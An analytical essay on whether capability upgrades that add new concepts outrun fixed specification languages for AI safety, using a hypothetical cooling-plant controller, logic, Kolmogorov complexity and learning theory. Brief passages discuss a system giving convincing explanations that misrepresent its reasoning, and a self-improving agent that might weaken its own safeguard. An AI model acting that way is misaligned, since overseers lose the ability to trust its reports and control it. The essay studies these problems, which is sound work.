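# Whether AI upgrades that introduce new concepts outrun any fixed specification language

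## What it means for an upgrade to outrun a specification

A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do, so that someone can check the system against it. Engineers write specifications for compilers, cryptographic libraries and reactor controls, and some AI safety researchers hope to write them for advanced AI systems, so that a proof could show a system to be safe before anyone relies on it. An upgrade is any change that makes a system more capable, whether made by people or by the system itself. The author of a specification has to choose its basic terms at the start, but an upgraded system may use new concepts that group situations in ways those terms don't name. If every upgrade brings more of these concepts, the part of the system that nobody can specify might grow as the system improves.

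Wing's 1990 survey, *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods*, defines a specification language as a notation, a universe of objects, and a rule that fixes which objects satisfy which sentences. Each sentence picks out the set of objects that satisfy it. When the objects are programs, a program is correct relative to a specification if it belongs to the set that specification picks out. If no sentence picks out a particular set of programs, nobody can use the language to require exactly that set. A language is fixed if its basic terms and rules are settled before the upgrade. Terms added later can only be shorthand for expressions it already has.

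Nuclear regulation shows a practical reason to write a specification beforehand. A US reactor operator may make many changes to a plant without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under the federal rule on such changes, eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, the decision depends on a safety analysis report that the operator already has on file. The operator needs a licence amendment if, for example, the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report covers. Without the earlier report, there would be no baseline for comparison, and whoever proposed the change could decide what counted as acceptable after seeing the results. The operator also needs an amendment if the change makes possible an accident "of a different type than any previously evaluated". The drafters evidently expected some changes to fall outside the report's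 categories, and they sent those changes to the regulator. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators use calculated risk figures in these reviews, as Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes. These figures add up only the accidents that analysts have already thought to model, so they help least with an accident of a new type.

Much software has no specification, so an upgrade has nothing to outrun. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the software verification company Galois, lists stability under change among the marks of a useful formal specification. It also expresses doubt that anyone today could write a precise and coherent one for a web browser. A cooling plant is easier to specify.

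### Three upgrades to a cooling plant

A hypothetical controller reads the temperature, the pressure and the position of a relief valve once a second, and can move the valve. Its specification uses those three readings, plus time, arithmetic, comparison and the usual logical words. It requires that the pressure never exceed 80 bar, and that the valve be fully open within five seconds whenever the pressure passes 70 bar.

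The first upgrade makes the controller respond to the ratio of pressure to temperature, which for a gas in a fixed volume tracks how much gas is present. The old vocabulary has no word for this ratio, but an engineer can define one by writing *R = P / T*. Any requirement on *R* can then be rewritten as a requirement on the old readings, so "*R* stays below 0.25" becomes "*P* stays below 0.25 times *T*". The definition must yield exactly one value in every case, so the temperature has to be in kelvin, where it never reaches zero. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gave a similar example from a warehouse. If the records list every delivery and every withdrawal, the expected stock is their running sum, and a word for it makes descriptions more convenient without letting anyone describe anything new.

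For the second upgrade, the engineers train a neural network with ten million parameters on the plant's history. The network uses the last hour of readings to classify the plant's condition as "steady" or "disturbed", and the controller opens the valve early when the network outputs "disturbed". Like most neural networks, it only multiplies, adds and compares, and the specification language can express all three operations. So "disturbed" can be defined in the old terms by writing out the whole network. At ten characters per parameter, the definition would be a hundred million characters long, or about 33,000 pages, and an engineer who read it all would still not know what "disturbed" means.

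In this case an expression exists, but it is too long to write, read or check. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for machine concepts, but concede that a description in ordinary language may exist for any concept, "albeit a potentially long and cumbersome one". They compare this to having to describe a house from scratch each time because the word "house" doesn't exist. The 33,000 pages have another problem. Wing pointed out that a programming language with a well-defined meaning is itself a specification language. The network's own code therefore already counts as a specification of the network, and the network will always pass a check against it, so the approver learns nothing from the pass.

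The third upgrade adds a microphone to the main pipe. The new controller detects the sound of a growing crack and lowers the pressure while the crack is still too small to affect temperature, pressure or valve position. Two plants, one with a crack and one without, could therefore have the same three readings at every second. Any formula built from the old readings is true of both plants or false of both, so no formula, however long, is true of exactly the cracked ones. Logicians use proofs of this form to show that a term has no definition. This is an expressive gap, meaning that no expression in the language picks out the concept.

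Both gaps depend on the starting vocabulary. Without arithmetic, the language could not express even the ratio, and if it had included a word for cracks from the start, the microphone would create no expressive gap. A vocabulary can also describe things the sensors cannot detect, although this plant's happens not to. Jackson imagined a customer who wants a lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. That requirement is easy to write down, but no machine attached to ordinary lift equipment can meet it, because a button press does not identify who pressed it. Meeting the requirement would take better equipment but no change to the language.

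### A formula for "about to fail"

Suppose next that an engineer writes a formula for "about to fail": the pressure has risen for ten minutes while the valve stood fully open. The formula is short and uses only old terms, so neither gap applies. A computer can check the controller against it. But how would anyone know that the formula is right?

The plant's records might help a little. Suppose the plant has failed three times in thirty years, and the formula was true before each failure and false on ordinary days. Many other formulas would pass the same test but give different results for a fourth failure. A fidelity gap exists when an expression is available but nobody has shown that it means what its author intended.

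A program can be proved to meet its specification and still not do what was intended. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a verifier will accept the proof. The paper's test set includes 182 pairs of an English requirement and a contract in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, in which the contract passes verification but does not match the requirement.

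Old terms can have the same defect. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open while control-room instruments indicated that it was closed, according to the NRC. Jackson traced the error to a missing definition. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve, and nobody had defined "valve shut" clearly enough to rule out using the current as a substitute. "Valve position" is one of the imaginary cooling plant's three basic readings, so its engineers could make the same mistake without any upgrade.

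The general difficulty, according to Lahiri (2026) in *Intent Formalization*, is that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. A specification can still be partly tested by checking that it accepts right answers and rejects deliberately spoiled ones. Lahiri reports that automated tests of this kind exposed a flaw in a specification that expert reviewers had rated "strong". It was meant to describe the elements common to two lists, but an empty list again satisfied it.

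But the method needs someone who can recognise a right answer. This is easy for lists and hard for "about to fail", because people may not learn the answer until the pipe bursts. It is harder still for a concept the controller has learned, because a definition could be faithful to what the controller responds to or to what the operators care about. Writing out the whole network captures the first exactly, but doesn't settle whether anyone should worry about a "disturbed" plant. The classifier can thus have both a cost gap and a fidelity gap.

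### Ways to add a term

The engineers can respond to a new concept by adding a word for it, and logicians classify such additions by what they change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions gives two exact criteria, where *L* is the old language and *L⁺* is the enlarged one.

- Eliminability: for every formula of *L⁺* there is a formula of *L* that is provably equivalent to it in *L⁺*.
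- Conservativeness: every formula of *L* that is provable in *L⁺* was already provable in *L*.

A definitional extension meets both. The ratio *R* is of this kind, and so, on paper, is the classifier's "disturbed".

A conservative extension has to meet only the conservativeness criterion, so it can include terms that no expression in the old language can replace. Suppose the engineers add the term "cracked" with a single axiom, that a cracked pipe stays cracked. The axiom is consistent with any old readings, because it holds if the pipe never cracks, so adding it proves nothing new about temperature, pressure or the valve. The engineers can now write the requirement they wanted, that the pressure must drop below 40 bar within a minute of a crack appearing.

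"Cracked" is also a new primitive, a term that the old ones cannot define. Its meaning comes from outside the language, from somebody pointing at cracks or giving a rule for recognising them. "Actual stock" is a similar term in Jackson's warehouse. The expected stock is a sum over records, but the actual stock is what a person finds by counting the items on the shelves, and people need a separate word for it to state that nothing has gone missing.

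A new primitive can also come with axioms that are not conservative. Suppose the engineers assume that any pipe that has ever passed 75 bar is cracked, and that the pressure in a cracked pipe falls every hour. Together these axioms imply that once the pressure has passed 75 bar, it falls every hour. This is a new claim about the old readings, stated entirely in the old vocabulary, and quite possibly false. An approver who looked only at the new vocabulary would miss it.

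### What exactly might grow

The growth claim is that the unspecifiable share of an upgrade rises with capability. People who argue over it can mean at least three things: that the number of unspecifiable features rises, that their share of all features rises, or that their share of the features that matter for safety rises. Invented figures for one system and two possible upgrades show how much these can differ.

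| System | Unspecifiable features | Share of all features | Share of safety-relevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 4 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| After upgrade A | 10 | 10 of 100 (10%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| After upgrade B | 12 | 12 of 30 (40%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

Upgrade A mostly adds features that are easy to specify, so the overall share of features beyond the specification halves, yet half of the safety-relevant features are now beyond it. Upgrade B adds many obscure features that affect, for instance, only the electricity bill. The number of features beyond the specification triples and their share doubles, but the approver is better off than before. The safety-relevant share is the one that matters for approving an upgrade, and it is also the hardest to measure, because someone must first decide which features affect safety.

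The figures also depend on which gap makes a feature "unspecifiable". Of the three concepts that the cooling plant gained, one is unspecifiable if we count only expressive gaps, and two are if we also include concepts that take too many resources to specify. The number of features also depends on who is counting. An operator would count the classifier as one feature, but a researcher who studies its parts might count thousands.

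A new concept inside the system does not always make a new requirement necessary. The controller with the microphone still has to keep the pressure under 80 bar, and an engineer can test that without needing a word for cracks. Wing counted it as a fault, "implementation bias", when a specification constrains properties that nobody can observe from outside. An upgrade outruns a specification in a way that should worry an approver when people who understood the new system would want a requirement that the old terms cannot express in a usable and trustworthy way.

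Researchers take three main positions on whether upgrades will increasingly outrun specifications. Some hold that more capable systems will rely increasingly on concepts people lack. Hewitt and colleagues take a related view of human vocabulary, predicting that superhuman machines will probably widen the communication gap. Defenders of a fixed language reply that a rich enough one can define any later concept, so the only open question is how long the definitions will be. A third group would add terms to the specification at each upgrade. To keep the old requirements in force, they would use an abstraction function, which maps the new system's states to the states the old specification describes.

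They disagree on four points. The first is how well formal methods have coped when computing produced concepts that existing specification languages lacked. The second is whether requirements and measurements survived when scientists replaced the concepts behind them. The third is whether AI systems' concepts move away from human ones as the systems improve. The growth claim is much weaker if the concepts don't move away. The fourth is whether anyone can check definitions that an AI has written. If nobody can, a fixed language and an extended one will both supply formulas for "about to fail" that operators have no good reason to trust.

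## The case that the undescribed part grows with capability

Machines already seem to sort the world differently from people, and Hewitt and colleagues take this as a premise. They picture human concepts and machine concepts as two sets that partly overlap. Even a concept that seems to be shared, such as whether a text is positive in tone, probably differs between the two on close inspection. Their example of a concept outside the overlap comes from the program AlphaGo's 2016 win over the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised expert players. It may have rested on a general pattern that people had never thought of, and Hewitt and colleagues write that nobody yet understands the concept behind it.

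Human and machine concepts can differ without the gap between them growing. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap could narrow while machines were approaching human ability, but that machines which surpass it will do things people don't know how to do, and communication will get harder. They are responding to a view they call automatic convergence, which holds that the overlap expanded quickly as language models went from barely coherent paragraphs to poetry and working code, and that further scaling will close the remaining gap. They add that one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, for reasons nobody can yet explain.

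This reply moves too quickly from skill to vocabulary. The rules of Go define a legal move and a win in a few lines, so anyone can use them to check AlphaGo's 37th move without the concept behind it, just as an engineer can test the 80-bar limit without a word for cracks. The prompt example suggests that some difference will persist, but not that it will grow. However, few safety questions have explicit rules like Go's, and the argument is stronger when the existing vocabulary has no word for the harm itself, as with the cracked pipe.

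Hewitt and colleagues also answer people who think that existing words suffice. They argue that long descriptions are cumbersome and don't combine, whereas the word "house" can be used to form "houseboat" and "courthouse". They also doubt that mapping every circuit in a network would explain it, since biologists have mapped all the connections in a small worm's nervous system without understanding the worm. Both replies concern a gap between the concepts machines use and those people can easily describe, which new words could narrow. Chess grandmasters have already learned some concepts from the program AlphaZero. The gap would widen only if machines formed such concepts faster than people can learn and name them.

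### Harm measured in bits

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, tries to measure the gap. Let *O* be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let *I* be the information in a specification. The entropy *H(O)* measures the uncertainty about the classification without the specification. A situation that is equally likely to be harmful or harmless contributes one bit. The mutual information *I(O;I)* is the number of those bits that the specification removes. Young calls *I(O;I)/H(O)* the safety-capability ratio, which equals 1 if the specification determines every classification. In Young's illustration, the harm labels on a thousand medical triage scenarios have an entropy of 0.8 bits and the system accounts for 0.4, so the ratio is 0.5.

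Young's central theorem is that the ratio is always below 1 when the truth about harm lies outside the specification. Young sketches a proof: an external truth contains information that the specification lacks, but a ratio of 1 would mean that the specification lacked nothing, so the ratio cannot be 1. The first step assumes what it should prove. Suppose a pipe bursts exactly when the pressure passes 80 bar. The bursting is external to any document, yet a one-line specification predicts it perfectly, so the ratio is 1.

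Harm may still be a special case, because people disagree about what it is. A hospital choosing between five moderately injured patients and one severely injured patient could minimise total harm or minimise the worst harm to any one person. Both rules are short and precise, but people dispute which is right. Young proposes to measure *H(O)* by how much people disagree over labels, so some of the measured gap would be moral disagreement. Enlarging the language would not remove that part, which would exist even without an upgrade.

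An upgrade can raise or lower the ratio. Suppose there are ten kinds of outcome, each with an independent 50% chance of being harmful, and the specification settles eight of them. The upgrade then makes ten more kinds possible.

| Situation | Bits of uncertainty about harm | Bits the specification settles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| After: the specification settles none of the new kinds | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |
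| After: old rules, or newly added ones, settle nine of the new kinds | 20 | 17 | 0.85 |
| After: each new kind is harmful exactly when a particular old kind is | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |

The ratio halves only if the new outcomes raise questions that can't be answered from the old outcomes, the old rules don't cover them, and nobody adds rules that do. Young says the gap persists even if the truth about harm changes or the specification is partly learned. But a gap can persist while it shrinks, as it would if the ratio went from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. Young lists the claim that the ratio falls with capability as a prediction for others to test, not as a proved result.

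Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, argues more directly that the undescribed part grows, and traces the problem to specifications that close, meaning that they stop updating in response to the system they govern. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, which at the time means giving clear explanations. The system later becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. "Transparent" could now mean explaining clearly or explaining accurately, and the old specification cannot separate the two. This is a plausible way for a frozen specification to fail, but English can express the missing distinction, as the sentences above show, and the developers left it out because it had not yet mattered.

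The ratio would be a poor guide even if someone could measure it, because entropy doesn't depend on severity. A catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance contributes only about 0.011 bits, so a specification that settled ten even-odds questions about minor damage but missed the catastrophe would score about 0.999.

### Improvements that a machine cannot prove

Young's ratio leaves open who updates the specification. A purer case is a machine that rewrites itself while nobody extends its language from outside. Schmidhuber (2003) designed one on paper in *Gödel Machines*. Its initial code contains axioms about its hardware, its possible rewards and costs, its environment and its own program, along with a utility function it must maximise. While ordinary code works on the task, a proof searcher generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove, for each, that switching to it now gives higher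 utility than keeping the current program and continuing to search. When the searcher finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the searcher. Since continuing to search could turn up other rewrites, the proof also establishes that switching now is better than waiting for one of those.

Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system of this sort, if it can express ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. One of them may be the statement that a particular rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must then ignore the rewrite, even with unlimited computing power, and that a realistic machine will also miss rewrites whose proofs take too long. A supporter of the growth claim could add that people chose the axioms when the machine was simple, so the machine might have to ignore more improvements as the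 best remaining ones come to depend on ideas further from those axioms.

But the machine has already described every rewrite it passes over, because it must write down the new program and the theorem about it in the original language before it can look for a proof. The machine never runs rewrites it cannot prove useful. It may change its axioms, for example by adding theorems that follow from them, and it may change its utility function only if the new one is provably better by the standards of the old. Skipping unprovable rewrites makes the machine less capable than it could have been, but the running system stays within its original specification. Developers who didn't wait for proofs would run some of the skipped rewrites, and the old axioms might then guarantee nothing about the result.

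Gödel's theorem also does not imply that the missed share rises. It guarantees that some statements are unprovable, but not how many. Schmidhuber considers a harsher result, Rice's theorem, which might mean that only trivial improvements are provable in general. He replies that the theorem concerns infinite domains, whereas a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

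Schmidhuber's machine can also learn from outside. One instruction copies part of the machine's memory into a proof as an established fact, such as that four specific bits were 1001 at a given time. If engineers connected the cooling plant's microphone, its recordings could enter proofs through this instruction. The machine could reason about the bits immediately, but it would have no grounds for inferring a crack from them unless its axioms already linked sounds to cracks.

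### New information and new concepts

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj et al., 2026) argues that the Gödel machine never gets beyond what follows from its first axioms, and proves a limit on every closed system. The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given object. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits.

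Hegelich and colleagues assume that each time a system replaces its formal framework (its language, axioms and rules of inference), the new framework adds some minimum amount of information that the earlier ones don't determine. The complexity of the system's whole history then grows at least in proportion to the number of replacements, *n*. But if the system is closed, with a fixed finite description, a fixed computable rule for changing its state and a fixed starting point, a program can reproduce that history by running the rule. The program needs only the system's description and *n*, which takes about 2 log₂ *n* bits to write.

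If a closed system has a million-bit description and each replacement adds a hundred new bits, its history would contain at least two million bits after 20,000 replacements. But the program that reproduces that history would need only the original million bits, about 29 more, and a fixed overhead. These can't both be true, so a closed system cannot keep producing frameworks that are new in this sense.

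This limits what a system can generate by itself, whereas the growth claim concerns what people can describe. Hegelich and colleagues encode every framework as a finite string of zeros and ones under one fixed scheme. One notation is enough to write down the axioms of each new framework, although axioms containing the word "cracked" would not tell a reader which pipes are cracked. The full history of frameworks grows without limit, but an approver has to deal with only the current system, and a later framework can be simpler than the one it replaced.

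Outside input also violates the assumption that the system is closed. Hegelich and colleagues list external information among the things that could change to lift the limit, along with the system's language, its transition rules and its description of itself. Nearly every AI system in use gets such information from users or sensors.

Once the system is open, though, new information need not bring new concepts. A controller that logged a coin flip every second would add about one irreducible bit per second to its history but would never need more than two symbols. The ratio *R*, by contrast, was a new concept that took only a few characters to define. Coin flips are also useless for learning about cracks. According to a theorem in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), no algorithm, even a randomized one, can reliably create information about a given target. To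 learn about them, the controller needs the microphone, which the plant's engineers can listen to as well. Outside input gives the growth claim some support only if the system takes in much more than its specifiers can follow.

### Learning more than the evidence supports

A system can also come to consider more hypotheses than it has data to test. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when this makes the standard guarantees of learning theory fail. Under these guarantees, a learner with enough examples will very probably choose a predictor almost as good as the best one available to it, whatever distribution the examples come from. How many examples it needs depends on the VC dimension of the available predictors, which is the size of the largest set of points that they can label in every possible way.

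In one example, an agent classifies numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree up to *d* have a VC dimension of *d* + 1, so raising the degree from 9 to 99 raises the dimension from 10 to 100 and increases the number of examples needed in the worst case roughly tenfold. An agent that judges itself by its fit to existing data has no reason to stop raising the degree, because doing so never makes the best available fit worse. Wang and colleagues prove that the learning guarantee holds if and only if the VC dimension of everything the agent can reach, combined, stays below a fixed limit. Checking each step separately isn't enough. A set containing one predictor has dimension zero, but an agent that could move freely among such sets could reach every possible predictor.

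Wang and colleagues also propose a safeguard under which the agent may accept a change only if the error on separate validation data falls by a sufficient margin, and only if the new predictors belong to a family whose capacity was capped before anyone looked at those data. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least a chosen amount. If the error starts at 30 per cent and can't fall below 10 per cent, and each change must reduce it by at least two percentage points, the agent can make at most ten changes. The agent must also be unable to weaken the safeguard, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have fully solved that problem.

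None of this creates an expressive gap, because "the sign of a polynomial of degree *d*" covers every set of predictors in the example, however large *d* becomes. But the agent can no longer be sure it has chosen the right predictor, which is close to the problem with the formula for "about to fail". Three failures in thirty years were too few to pick out one formula, and a system that can represent more candidates may need more failures to choose between them. If the upgrade also makes the plant safer, the system will have fewer failures to learn from. The growth claim is therefore stronger for fidelity gaps than for expressive gaps.

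The case has limits, because the guarantees cover the worst possible distribution of data, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do far better than such bounds predict. Their proof that an agent will keep enlarging its hypotheses until learning fails also assumes a utility function that directly rewards greater capacity. An agent without that reward might still cross the limit, but it would not have to.

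### The premise that is still missing

New concepts alone don't raise the unspecifiable share, as the invented figures for upgrade B showed. Suppose the specification misses 2 of 10 safety-relevant features and an upgrade adds five more. If engineers can specify all but one of the five, the share stays at 20 per cent, or 3 of 15. If they can specify all but two, it rises to about 27 per cent, unless they have meanwhile learned to specify one of the older features, which keeps it at 20 per cent. The share keeps growing with capability only if the safety-relevant features each upgrade adds are unspecifiable more often than the existing ones, by enough to outpace what people learn to specify in the meantime.

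The difficulty of specifying many tasks doesn't by itself show that the undescribed part grows with capability. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) treats a specification as a program that decides whether other programs are acceptable, and reports a conjecture that for many tasks this program would need over a million lines. It calls translation and content recommendation, among other tasks, extremely hard to specify. But translation was no easier to specify before computers could do it well. If the conjecture is true, the unspecifiable share is already large, so it has less room to grow.

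Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to supplying the premise. They model an agent that maximises a score over outcomes, where the score only approximates what its designer wants. An incompetent agent does little harm with a bad score. A robot with random controls, for instance, falls over. A very capable agent can reach extreme outcomes that score well but that the designer would hate. Under the conditions of their model, a designer who wants to prevent this has to convey a prohibitively large amount of information about the real preferences, and a message of *k* bits cannot convey more than *k* bits. The set of possible outcomes is fixed from the start, so the need for so much information comes from the agent's capability, without any new concepts.

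The result applies to a fixed score that a very capable agent maximises. A limit such as "keep the pressure below 80 bar" can exclude whole regions of outcomes, including ones that nobody has thought about. Marklund and colleagues also prove that restricting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes, so a designer can trade some capability for a shorter message. The length of message needed depends on how much about the value of some outcomes can be inferred from the value of others. People could not judge a billion outcomes one at a time, but a short rule that settled most of them would make the task manageable. Supporters of the growth claim would have to show that such rules cover less and less of what matters as systems become more capable.

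## The case that one fixed language can define every later concept

Defenders of a fixed language build their case on the fact that an upgraded system does everything it does with a new concept by running a program. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer, the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of rules. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, shows how to number all such machines and how to build a universal one, which takes a number *i* and an input *x*, reconstructs the rules of machine *i* and carries them out on *x*. Many other systems can do the same, and Bédard lists Python, the typesetting program TeX and the game Minecraft among them. A specification language that can describe one universal machine can therefore describe every program.

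Suppose the cooling plant's language has a term *Run(i, x)* for the output of program *i* on input *x*. The neural network that sorts the plant's condition into "steady" and "disturbed" is a program, so it has a number, say *d*. The engineers can define the new word *Disturbed(h)* as *Run(d, h) = 1*, where *h* is the last hour of readings written as a single number. The old language could already express *Run(d, h) = 1* before anyone trained the network, but nobody had a reason to pick out *d* from the other numbers.

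The language doesn't need *Run* as a basic term, because whole-number arithmetic with the words "every" and "some" can define it. Exponentiation is a simpler example of how this works. Textbooks define it by two equations, *m*⁰ = 1 and *m*ⁿ⁺¹ = *m*ⁿ · *m*, the second of which defines each power in terms of the previous one. Arithmetic can avoid that self-reference because a single number can encode a whole list of numbers. "*m*ⁿ = *k*" then means that some list starts with 1, reaches *k* after *n* steps, and has each entry after the first equal to *m* times the one before. *Run* can be defined the same way, using a list of successive tape contents. Set theory contains arithmetic, and so does the type theory behind Lean, a system for writing mathematical definitions and proofs that a computer can check. Both can also define many properties that no program could test. The argument doesn't cover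 some practical specification languages, including several for requirements about time, which are deliberately much weaker.

A fixed language can also describe a system that rewrites itself. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, treats everything that can change in such an agent, including the part that makes the improvements, as one finite state. Lu proves that if a computer could carry out each revision, one program fixed in advance can simulate the entire process through any number of revisions. So if the process always answers some type of yes-or-no question, a program written at the start could have answered it as well. Lu allows that the agent could still improve within this limit, for example by adding remembered answers to a table and getting faster on more and more questions. But if engineers attach a new outside source of answers, the agent may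 be able to decide questions that it couldn't decide before, and a description of its concepts may need a term for that source.

### Definitions that do their job

The definition of "disturbed" meets both conditions for a definitional extension. It is eliminable, because anyone can replace *Disturbed(h)* with *Run(d, h) = 1* wherever it occurs. It is also conservative, meaning that the new word can't help anyone prove something new about the pressure. Making the same replacement in every line of a proof that uses the word gives a proof of the same conclusion without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the need for conservativeness by noting that nobody can make Mercury larger than Venus by stipulation.

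Neither condition requires a definition to match what people meant beforehand. Set theorists define the ordered pair ⟨*x*, *y*⟩ as the set {{*x*}, {*x*, *y*}}. This makes *x* a member of a member of the pair, which is not part of the ordinary idea of a pair. Mathematicians accept the definition because set theory proves that it meets the one essential requirement, that two pairs are equal exactly when their first components are equal and their second components are equal. A defender of a fixed language could treat safety terms the same way, but nobody has stated the requirements for "about to fail" precisely enough to prove that a definition meets them.

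### The length of a definition

Eliminating definitions can make a formula much longer. Suppose *calm₀(t)* means that the pressure changes by less than 1 bar during the second that starts at *t*. The engineers define *calm₁(t)* as "*calm₀(t)* and *calm₀(t + 1)*", which covers two seconds, then *calm₂(t)* as "*calm₁(t)* and *calm₁(t + 2)*", which covers four, and so on. Each definition uses the previous one twice, so the number of copies of *calm₀* in the full formula doubles at every step. The page counts below assume 20 characters per copy and 3,000 characters per page.

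| Definition | Period it covers | Copies of *calm₀* after elimination | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| *calm₁₀* | 17 minutes | 1,024 | 7 |
| *calm₂₀* | 12 days | 1,048,576 | 7,000 |
| *calm₃₀* | 34 years | 1,073,741,824 | 7.2 million |

Thirty short lines expand into over a billion copies of the first formula. Eliminability guarantees only that this expansion exists, so the engineers don't have to write it out. They can keep the thirty lines, or write in one line that *calm₀(s)* holds for every second *s* from *t* to *t* + 2³⁰ − 1. The one-line version is possible because the expansion is so regular. The ten million parameters behind "disturbed" may have no such pattern. The gap in effort therefore depends on the shortest form of a definition that people can find, not on its length after elimination.

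Kolmogorov complexity makes the idea of a shortest form exact. It depends on the programming language, but a result known as the invariance theorem limits how much. Let *K_U(x)* be the length of the shortest program for *x* in a universal language *U*, and *K_V(x)* the same for another language *V*. Then, for every *x*,

*K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c*

where *c* depends on the two languages but not on *x*. To prove this, someone writes an interpreter for *V* in *U*. That is always possible because, as *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* explains, a programming language is itself a computable mapping, and a universal language can encode any of those. The interpreter followed by the shortest *V* program is a *U* program for *x*, and *c* is the length of the interpreter.

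Defenders of a fixed language can argue that new concepts lengthen its descriptions by no more than a fixed amount. Suppose people invent a language *V* after the upgrade, with all the new concepts built in, and an interpreter for it in the old language takes 100,000 bits. The old language then never needs more than 100,000 extra bits to describe anything that *V* can describe. If a description in *V* takes a billion bits, the increase is at most 0.01 per cent. *Quantum Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Classical Descriptions* concludes that the choice of language doesn't affect how succinctly an algorithm can be expressed, apart from the fixed number of bits needed for translation.

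However, the theorem puts no limit on the constant, and *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that it can be arbitrarily large in practice. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to rig a language by copying an existing one but making one very short program print a particular long string. That string is very simple in the new language. The theorem still holds, because an interpreter for the rigged language has to contain whatever produces the string. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov assumed that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* would be almost a definite number.

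An upgraded controller resembles the rigged language more than it resembles Kolmogorov's reasonable ones. Inside the controller, "disturbed" is a single signal. An interpreter that defines this signal in the old language has to include the network, which takes a hundred million characters unless someone finds a shorter form. The engineers include it only once, and each further requirement about disturbed plants then adds only a few characters. But the next upgrade brings a new network and a new constant. The theorem covers only one pair of languages at a time, so the constants could grow without limit over a series of upgrades. Invariance is therefore compatible with a gap in description length that widens at every upgrade.

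No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so nobody can settle the question by measuring the shortest definitions. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits, and that string would then have a short program after all. Finding a shorter definition of "disturbed" shows that the old one was longer than necessary, but there is no general way to confirm that a definition is as short as possible. Bédard proves by counting that most strings hardly compress. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Trained networks aren't random strings, though, so the count doesn't show that their definitions must be long.

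### Concepts that no formula defines

In any given language, some properties have no definition, however long. Formulas are finite strings of symbols, so we can list the ones that describe numbers as *F₁*, *F₂*, *F₃* and so on. Call a number *n* "contrary" if it does not satisfy *Fₙ*. If some formula *Fₖ* defined this property, then *k* would be contrary exactly when it was not, so no formula on the list defines it. Georg Cantor invented this diagonal argument to show that nobody can list all the real numbers, and the same reasoning shows there are far more properties than formulas.

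No upgrade can use this surplus, because programs are also finite strings, and every property a program can test has a formula that uses *Run*. An upgrade can't make a system of programs sort its inputs into contrary numbers and others, because the program that did the sorting would give "contrary" a definition.

The definition of "contrary" given above was in English, and it used the word "satisfy" about formulas of the language itself. Alfred Tarski proved in 1933 that a language containing arithmetic cannot define its own truth. Suppose it had a formula *True(n)* that held exactly when sentence number *n* was true. Gödel had shown how to build sentences that refer to their own numbers, so for some *k*, sentence number *k* would be equivalent to "not *True(k)*". That sentence would be true exactly when it was not true. A richer language can define truth for a poorer one, as set theory does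 for arithmetic, but it cannot define its own truth. Logicians can also add "true" to arithmetic as a new primitive, with the axiom "*True(n)* if and only if *S*" for each old sentence *S* with number *n*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this addition is conservative (it proves no new sentences in the old language) but not eliminable (some sentences that use "true" have no equivalent in the old language).

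Tarski's theorem might matter for an upgrade if a later controller wrote reports and the operators required that it never report a falsehood. If every report has a form such as "the pressure is below *p* bar", the old language can state the requirement one form at a time. The theorem prevents this only if the controller may assert any sentence of the specification language. An AI system that writes mathematics might come close to having that freedom, but a cooling plant's controller doesn't need it.

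Upgrades are much more likely to meet a limit that Alessandro Padoa described in 1900. His method shows that a set of axioms does not define a new term by finding two situations that satisfy all the axioms and match on every old term but differ on the new one. The two plants with identical readings, one cracked and one intact, are such a pair. Suppose both hold 400 kelvin and 60 bar at every second with the valve shut, and the crack is a hairline that was there from the start. Both plants satisfy the axiom that a cracked pipe stays cracked, so that axiom does not define "cracked" in the old terms.

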